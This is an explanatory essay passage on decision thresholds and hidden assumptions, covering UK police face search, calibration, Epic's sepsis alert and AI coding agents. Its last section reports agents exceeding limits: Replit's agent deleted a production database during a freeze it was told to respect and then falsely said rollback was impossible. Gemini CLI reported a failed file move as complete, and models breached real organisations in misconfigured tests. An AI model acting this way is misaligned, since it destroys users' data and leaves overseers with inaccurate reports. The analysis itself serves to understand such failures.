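The government had the findings long before it published them. The laboratory shared draft results with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software gave more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

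Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads after the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council went back to the old threshold. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the threshold increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the announcement of the increase and the reversal to November 2024. On either account, the stricter setting lasted for weeks.

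At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have given the police about 10,500 fewer candidate lists. How much that mattered depends on how many of those lists contained the right person, and the test results give a rough estimate. Suppose the higher setting was 0.90 and worked as it did in the laboratory, finding 92% of the people in the database with no false positives. A 14% return rate then means that about 15% of suspects were in the database. At the old setting, 56% of searches returned a list. These suspects would account for about 15 of those 56 percentage points, and the other 41, nearly three-quarters of the lists, would have contained only wrong people.

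If instead nearly all the old leads were good, the higher threshold lost three-quarters of the suspects police had been finding. That does not fit the laboratory's results unless police pictures are much worse than the volunteers', which they may well be. In a 2025 experiment by University of Cambridge researchers, Essex Police's live system identified only 50.7% of paid actors on its watchlist, Biometric Update reports, while the National Physical Laboratory measured 89% for Corsight's software at the same threshold of 55. The software versions may have differed, but street cameras also take worse pictures than photographers do.

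The truth probably lies between the two readings. Settling the question would require a record of which candidates turned out to be the right person, but the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations.

### The case for the lower threshold

The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. Judging by the laboratory's table, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, but the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the value. According to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*, Amanda Blakeman, a chief constable who speaks for the NPCC, defended the return to the original threshold as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

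There is a serious argument for a low threshold. If the police miss a rapist because a score was 0.84, someone else may suffer, whereas a false candidate takes up only some of an officer's time if the officer spots the mistake. The police say officers do spot these mistakes. A trained operator looks at each candidate, an investigator looks again, and both must treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting. A low threshold makes sense if these checks are reliable.

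The check has to catch mistakes that are hard to spot, however, because the program has picked the closest likenesses out of 19 million pictures, so its wrong candidates look like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people candidate lists of this kind and found that untrained participants chose wrongly more than half the time for adult faces. Passport staff who routinely used such software did no better. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

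The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its review of police practice in November 2026. According to its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately as a result. According to NPCC figures on auditing, cited in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, seven forces had not appointed an auditor and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none.

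Face searches can lead to wrongful arrests. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He says he has never visited the city, and Big Brother Watch says officers held him for nine hours. It is unclear how often this happens. NPCC documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, and the inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any.

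### Developments since December 2025

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The government's main remedy is to replace the software. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia and says police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. In December 2025 it planned operational tests for early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that by November 2026 it expected police to be able to deploy the algorithm in 2027. The government also plans a law on police face recognition and an independent body with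 the power to pause its use. Police still search with version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Cognitec had already reached version 5.9 when the laboratory tested the old one, and it told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Better software makes the threshold easier to choose. According to an article in The Conversation, each of the 16 best algorithms in the US government's tests misses under 1% of people at a false positive rate of 0.3%. The article also suggests that lower accuracy for non-white faces is no longer a problem with the systems in use in the UK, which fits some of the live systems but not the national database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant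 differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63.

London's police used a threshold of 0.6 for live face recognition in 2024–25, and 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. Live systems compare faces with a watchlist of thousands of people, rather than with 19 million pictures.

### When a score can be read as a probability

A score is calibrated when it matches how often answers with that score are correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. For an image classifier, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 should be right.

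Anyone with labelled test cases can measure how closely a classifier's scores match its accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers. It scores 600 of them at 0.95, but only 540 (90%) are right, so the gap between score and accuracy is 5 points. It scores the other 400 at 0.70, but only 240 (60%) are right, a gap of 10 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. This classifier is overconfident because its scores are higher than its accuracy.

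Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large image classifiers of the time were more overconfident than smaller, older ones, and that a simple adjustment could reduce this. A classifier produces a raw number for each possible answer. It converts these into scores that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each raw number and dividing by the total. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 give the first answer a score of 0.94. Dividing all the raw numbers by 2 first lowers that score to 0.74 without changing the order of the answers. Developers choose the divisor that best fits a set of labelled cases. For one network, this reduced the average gap between score and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about 1.

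The repair holds for cases like those the developers used to choose the divisor. Police could calibrate a face search in a similar way by recording how often candidates with a given score were correct matches, but the result would apply only to that database, to pictures of similar quality, and to searches in which a similar share of suspects have a custody record.

### High scores for unfamiliar inputs

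Calibration cannot be relied on for inputs unlike the test cases, because of how a classifier computes its score. For example, a classifier might tell cats from dogs by weight alone. Trained on cats of about 4 kg and dogs of about 20 kg, it learns to compute 0.5 × (weight − 12) and convert the result into a score for "dog". A 4 kg animal scores 2%, a 12 kg animal 50% and a 20 kg animal 98%. These scores are sensible, but the same formula gives a 300 kg horse a score of more than 99.99% for "dog".

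The horse gets the highest score because it is furthest from the dividing line. The score measures only distance from that line, not distance from the animals in the training data. The classifier also has no way to output "neither", because its scores for cat and dog must add up to 100%. Dividing the raw number by 2, as in the repair above, reduces it from 144 to 72 but barely changes the score. A user who set the threshold at 99% to be careful would reject the ordinary dogs and accept the horse.

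In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of neural network becomes almost 100% confident in some answer as its input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. Pixel brightness is limited, so real pictures can only move so far, and the proof describes a tendency without giving an error rate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that several newer kinds of image classifier were well calibrated and stayed fairly well calibrated on altered pictures. Developers therefore have to measure whether a given system has the problem.

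Face search has a related weakness: two strangers can score highly because both pictures are bad. A blurred picture lacks the details that tell people apart, so its template may be close to those of other blurred faces. Raising the threshold removes some of these false matches, but it also removes correct matches from good pictures. Checking the picture itself, as in the eye clinics, deals with the cause. The detectors of unfamiliar inputs described in the section on aircraft landing do the same for other kinds of input.

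### Confidence in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. A developer could set a threshold on these probabilities, but they measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is correct. A model may split the probability between "Paris" and "The capital" as the start of an answer, even when both lead to the same fact, or it may assign a high probability to the wording of a false claim. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and compare that number with the share of answers that are right.

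AI models' stated confidence has been unreliable on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested leading models on expert-level questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3% right, with a calibration error of 89%, so it was nearly certain of answers that were nearly always wrong. This result overstates the problem, because the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, had failed. GPT-5, which came out later, got about 25% right, with a calibration error of about 50%. That is a large improvement, but its stated confidence is still far too inaccurate to use as a threshold.

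Part of the cause is how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A wrong answer then loses 3 points at a target of 75% and 9 points at 90%. Under this rule, a model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if *p* is greater than *t*.

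OpenAI's summary of that work compares two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They got nearly the same share right, 24% and 22%, so o4-mini's extra answers were almost all mistakes.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, introduced a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers than any other model, but in 88% of the cases where it did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining. Three months later, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 50%. Because the rate changed this much between two versions of one product, a threshold chosen for the first cannot simply carry over to the second.

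### What a stated threshold has to include

Essex Police wrote that it would set its live face recognition system "at 0.6 or above" so that error rates would be fair across groups. Biometric Update reports that Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a laboratory test of software by a different company, NEC. Essex used Corsight's software, which scores faces on another scale, with a threshold of 55. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so a threshold means little without the name and version of the software.

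A user also needs to know who can change the threshold. A chief constable sets it for the national database on behalf of the NPCC, and the Home Office issues no guidance on the value, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The 2024 change affected every force in the country, and the public learned of it a year later. South Wales Police publishes a threshold of 0.64 for its live system and allows officers to lower it only with a full rationale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

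The table applies this to the national database as it stood in November 2026.

| What to state | Why a user needs it | Position for the national database |
|---|---|---|
| Value, with software and version | Scores from other software mean something else | Cognitec version 5.5, with the value withheld |
| Who may change it | A change alters every result | A chief constable, for the NPCC |
| Database size | False matches multiply with the number of faces | About 19 million pictures, against 180,000 in the test |
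| Image quality | Poor pictures shift the scores | Sharp pictures in the test, varied ones in use |
| Error rates by group | An average hides who bears the mistakes | Published for five thresholds, on the test pictures |

In August 2026, after auditing five forces, the ICO recommended that police set and use image quality standards and check accuracy regularly, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Either measure would help fill the fourth row.

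Criminals seem unlikely to be able to exploit the threshold, so that risk does not seem to justify withholding it. A burglar who knows that it is 0.80 cannot tell what score a doorbell camera's picture of his face will get, and he already knows that covering his face helps. South Wales and Essex police publish their thresholds for live face recognition. A defence lawyer who knew the value could use the laboratory's table to look up the false positive rate for people like the client, and could ask how much higher the rate is when the search covers 19 million faces.

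## A hospital sepsis alert and its unstated assumptions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But doctors often can't tell when a patient is developing sepsis. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program to warn doctors of sepsis.

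Like a face search, the program compares a score with a threshold. But a hospital could use the threshold Epic recommended and still receive most of the correct warnings only after its doctors had begun to act.

### How the score works

The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies entries in a patient's record, including antibiotics, by fixed weights, adds up the products and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes during the hospital stay. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations.

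Epic suggested alerting staff at a score between 5 and 8. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a committee chose 6.

In Epic's internal documents, the model's area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Epic's result depended on which patients it tested, how it defined sepsis and which of the many scores it counted.

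*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model performs worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools results from a total cohort of 922,754 and finds an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance.

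Epic defined sepsis using billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh objects that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. If nobody recognised or billed a patient's sepsis, the patient was recorded in the training data as not having it.

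**Timing.** Scoring a patient every 20 minutes produces almost 300 scores over a four-day stay. Evaluators usually take the highest score before some cut-off, and a later cut-off includes scores from after the diagnosis.

### The validation at Michigan

An external validation tests a model on patients from outside its development data, preferably without the developer's involvement. In 2021 Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63. These are the results at the alert score of 6:

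| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12%, so staff would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Most of the alerts are false mainly because so few patients have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, about 66 have it, and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 934, or 159 patients, so only 22 of 181 alerts are correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about two in three alerts would be correct if half the patients had sepsis, and fewer than one in 25 if 2% had it.

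Even a model that caught all 66 sepsis cases with the same specificity would be right in only 29% of its alerts. For half the alerts to be right at the sensitivity measured at Michigan, the model could flag only about 2% of the patients without sepsis.

Staff also learned little from the absence of an alert. Of the patients without one, 95% did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

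An accurate alert may also be redundant. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 patients it flagged, with or without sepsis.

### Epic's objections

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that the threshold was "hypothetical" and low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic said doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one. It added that the model would likely have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

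The 183 patients matter, since any of them might have benefited from a warning. But the threshold of 6 was inside Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a different setting could not have raised it. EHRIntelligence quotes a later study in which higher thresholds reduced false alerts but missed too many patients and delayed the alerts.

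Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, and that the two sides differ over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. That difference fairly explains the gap between 0.63 and 0.76, but a hospital that compared only the two numbers would miss it.

### Predictions made before a doctor acted

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the model added to what clinicians already knew. The study covered 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. It recorded when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps to show how ill a patient is). Any of these orders can mean that somebody already suspects sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, a clinician placed one before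 the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

The researchers then computed the model's accuracy with three cut-offs, taking each patient's highest score before the cut-off.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

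The model performed no better than chance in the situation shown in the last row, where a warning would be most useful. About 5% of its alerts were right, and about 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so an alert did not help staff identify who had it. Three-quarters of the cases the model caught over the whole stay had not triggered an alert before somebody placed an order.

The state assumption here was that the record describes the patient's body, but part of it describes what doctors think. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture or antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the model can use it or the results that follow. The score then rises partly because of the doctor's suspicion, and the alert returns that suspicion to the doctor as a warning. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. A program that forecast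 rain by counting open umbrellas would have the same defect, and could score well over a whole day without warning anyone before the rain began.

Kamran and colleagues considered another explanation, that early predictions are harder because the record contains less information. At the first order, the record of a typical patient with sepsis contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. They therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's drop reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, that difficulty accounts for roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the rest may come from inputs that depend on clinicians' behaviour.

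Taking each patient's highest score also distorts the comparison. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five. The highest of the 250 scores for a patient without sepsis tends to exceed the highest of the 15 for a patient with sepsis, which lowers the AUC at the early cut-offs. Over the whole stay, the bias raises the AUC instead, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. So the early AUC of 0.47 probably understates the model's ability somewhat, and the whole-stay AUC of 0.87 overstates it.

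### Can a late alert still help?

A lactate test was the first order in 47% of the cases, and a doctor who has ordered one may not yet have decided to give antibiotics. An alert at that point adds little diagnostic information but may speed up treatment. In reply to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson made a related argument, saying that several organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

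MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran one of these studies in its emergency department. Patients whose alerts reached the staff got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. The results may differ because of who receives the alert and what they do next. A good result is evidence for the model combined with a particular hospital routine, so a hospital that installs only the model cannot assume it will get the same benefit.

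### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum and defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical standard. According to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The inputs still include medication administration.

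In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version did worse at every site. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the second version's AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. For the sepsis patients it flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is strong evidence that Epic largely fixed the timing problem.

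False alerts remain common because sepsis is rare. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital could not safely copy another's setting.

The second version also has an explicit boundary. Epic advises against relying on a score from the first hour unless the patient has a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, as refused patients might be in eye screening, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert.

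The study's definition of sepsis still depends on what clinicians do. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an untreated case counts as no sepsis. An alert could also prompt the orders that later confirm it. Wong and colleagues raise this concern and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

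Dutta and colleagues found that the choice of sepsis definition also considerably changed the second version's AUC, the share of its alerts that were right and its advance warning. Even Sepsis-3 may place the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and suggested starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert can therefore come hours before that onset and still come after many doctors would have started antibiotics.

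In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Which statements would have helped a hospital?

Epic disputed that the first model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about its accuracy and training. A hospital could therefore have discovered that antibiotics were an input, but it could not have learned from the formula alone how much less accurate the model was before a doctor ordered them.

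A few plain sentences in the documentation would have done more. The wording below is illustrative, and the figures come from Michigan.

| Statement | What a hospital could have done with it |
|---|---|
| "In training, sepsis began when a clinician ordered tests or treatment." | Seen that the model aimed at cases doctors had recognised, and asked about the ones they missed |
| "The inputs include antibiotics." | Counted how many alerts came before the first antibiotic order |
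| "Before any order for tests or treatment, the AUC is 0.47." | Declined to use the model as an early warning |
| "Where 7% of patients have sepsis, one alert in eight is right." | Worked out how many staff it needed to answer the alerts |

The third sentence is the most valuable, but it is also the hardest to supply because someone has to run the test first. Kamran and colleagues ran it using data that hospitals already have, since hospital records give the time of every order.

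A hospital learns little from a recommended threshold or from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 reported without a cut-off time. A reminder that clinicians should use their own judgment would not have exposed the problem either, because the model's scores already reflected that judgment. The advice to validate the model on local patients before use is good, but it could have misled a hospital that counted every score up to discharge. At Michigan that test gives an AUC of 0.87, better than Epic had claimed. The advice needs to specify which scores to count.

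Software could also enforce the limit. The record that the model reads includes the time of the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics, so the program could withhold a sepsis alert once a doctor has placed that order, or show the order beside the alert. Withholding alerts would remove redundant warnings, but it might also remove some that would speed up treatment, as alerts did in Cleveland.

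## AI agents that acted on unchecked beliefs about their surroundings

An AI agent carries out the next step itself, whereas Epic's sepsis model could only alert a person, who then decided what to do. Coding agents built on language models create, move and delete files on people's computers, and some can change a company's live database. Most of the operating limits behind their failures are state assumptions, such as "this folder exists" or "this is only the test copy". Waymo's cars also relied on assumptions about open lanes and prompt remote help, but their sensors monitor the road continuously, while an agent gets information about a disk only when it runs a command that reads it.

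### How an agent loses track

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program, often called a harness, that can run commands. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available commands, and the model writes a command. The harness runs it, adds the output to the text, and passes everything back to the model, which writes the next command. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the user stops it.

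The model has only that text to rely on. If an early command lists a folder and finds 40 files, the text still shows 40 files ten steps later, even if somebody has since deleted half of them.

The text can also be wrong from the start. A command may fail without printing an error, or the harness may not pass the error on. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one programmer describes coding tools that did not detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless. The text also has a maximum length, so older parts drop out. Another programmer's GitHub Copilot mangled a file and wrote that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but its text no longer contained enough of the original.

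Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, calls this "mental model drift". Drift does damage because later commands build on earlier ones. If an agent runs 20 commands that change something, and each has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed, the chance of at least one unnoticed failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the agent reads back the result after each command and catches 95% of the failures, that chance drops to about 1%. This takes 20 short reads.

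That sum treats failures as independent accidents, like parts wearing out in a machine. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, objects to carrying this assumption over from hardware to software. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur whenever that cause is present. An agent that misreads the output of one command may do so on every computer where the command behaves that way, and an average over many commands will hide the problem.

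### A missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, describes himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer. In July 2025 he was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates what followed to 21 July and links to a transcript. By Gupta's account and Vanlightly's reading of it, these were the steps:

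1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was running in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
3. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.
4. It ran commands to move the files to the new folder's address.
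5. It listed the old folder, found no files there, and reported this stage as complete.
6. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. It searched for the files in a folder that did not exist, and then wrote that it had lost his data.

The check in the fifth step could not confirm that the move had worked, because the old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed. Only checking the new folder could have shown which had happened. Gupta's analysis, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), identifies the missing step as a "read-after-write" check, which means reading back whatever a command was supposed to change.

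It is unclear how the files disappeared. Gupta's explanation is that the Windows move command renames a file if the destination does not exist, so each file would have taken the same new name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. He said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to work this out. One sceptical commenter on Hacker News wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name and stops with an error. Another pointed out that if Gupta were right, one file with the new folder's name would have survived, and the output showed no such file. The agent's last message also described the project folder as empty. Another possibility is that Gemini CLI's restriction to the project folder interfered with the agent's commands, which placed the new folder outside it.

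Checking the contents of the new folder would have prevented the loss under any of these explanations. If files overwrote each other, the developer should also block overwriting. If a restriction interfered, the developer should also make sure it reports a clear error to the model.

Asking the user to approve each command might not have helped much. Someone who sees a command to move all files to a new folder will probably approve it, because the command is correct if the folder exists. The problem was that the folder didn't exist, which the user couldn't have seen from the command.

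Gupta had been working in a separate test folder, so he lost little. He concluded that he was ready to pay for Anthropic's rival agent, Claude Code. Several commenters thought this was optimistic. One of them had given Claude a to-do list with one item already ticked, and Claude did that item anyway, deleting the existing database files and then writing new ones. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion counted how often the tools behave properly, but they suggest that the weakness is not limited to Google's product.

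### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software startup community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications from a user's instructions. According to Fortune (2025), he had a "code and action freeze" in place to prevent changes to the live production system. During the freeze, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

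Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to an article in The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had stated the limit clearly, more than once, but the deletion went through, so nothing outside the agent can have been enforcing it. Like Tesla's advice about where to use Autosteer, the limit was only an instruction, but here the user wrote it and the agent had to follow it.

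Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and, as SFist (2025) reports, announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state. Separation is a much stronger limit than an instruction because an agent with no connection to the production database cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces.

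Lemkin wrote that the agent had also wrongly told him a rollback was impossible in this case because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote, in a post quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. Both the agent and Lemkin could have checked Replit's quick-start guide, where, as The Stack quotes it, a rollback was already described as covering "any database changes".

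This second mistake could have done him more harm than the first, since a user who accepts that the data is gone may stop looking for it. Trying the rollback carried little risk, because if the agent was right, there was nothing left to lose. Other recovery attempts can be riskier, because deleted files often stay on a disk until something writes over them. If an agent misunderstands the situation and keeps running commands, it can destroy files that a person could have saved. After reading the Gemini transcript, Vanlightly was not sure he would want such an agent even to attempt a repair.

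Both agents also produced explanations of their own conduct. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Gemini CLI wrote of its "gross incompetence". These explanations are more output from the same model and are poor evidence of why it ran a command. One Hacker News commenter suggests showing this by writing a false transcript and asking the model why it did those things, and predicts that it will supply reasons. Another replied that the model can still search a long transcript faster than a person can. That helps in finding out whether a command returned an error, but not whether a backup exists if no command ever checked.

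### Real systems mistaken for practice ones

Fortune (2026) describes a later case in which a developer named Grigorev used an agent to clean up duplicate copies of a system. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which copy was real and what was safe to delete, and it erased the production system. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote afterwards that he had over-relied on the agent and that letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish had removed the safety checks.

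Deleting duplicates is a reasonable task, and every command may have succeeded, but the agent had the wrong label for one of the copies. Checking the result after each command would not have caught this, because each deletion would have removed the system it targeted. Catching the mistake requires a check before the first deletion that does not depend on the laptop's records, such as whether customers are currently using the copy.

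The same confusion came to light at Anthropic in July 2026, when the company disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that the models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. Such evaluations are supposed to be isolated so that the models attack only practice targets. The operators believed these tests were isolated when they were not.

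The operators were in a much better position than the models to check the assumption, because a real server and a practice server can return the same text to a model inside a test. A model whose instructions describe an exercise has some reason to treat every machine it can reach as part of that exercise. A developer could train a model to stop when a target looks real, but a good simulation also looks real, so this signal is weak in the tests where it matters. Before a test, a program inside the practice network can try to contact a harmless machine outside it, and the test should go ahead only if that attempt fails. The program has to repeat the attempt before every test, because somebody may change the network in between.

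In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this approach removes the hazard by temporarily stopping the activity. It is easy to verify but leaves open how the company will establish isolation when the tests resume.

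### Preconditions and contracts

Programmers have a long-standing way to write down assumptions like these. A precondition is something that must be true before a command runs if the command is to do what it promises. A postcondition is what will then be true afterwards. The computer scientist Tony Hoare set out rules for reasoning with them in 1969, and programmers now usually write them as

{P} C {Q}

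If P is true and the command C runs to completion, Q will be true. If C is "create a folder", P might be that the parent folder exists, the agent has permission to write there, and nothing there already has the new folder's name. Q is that the new folder exists.

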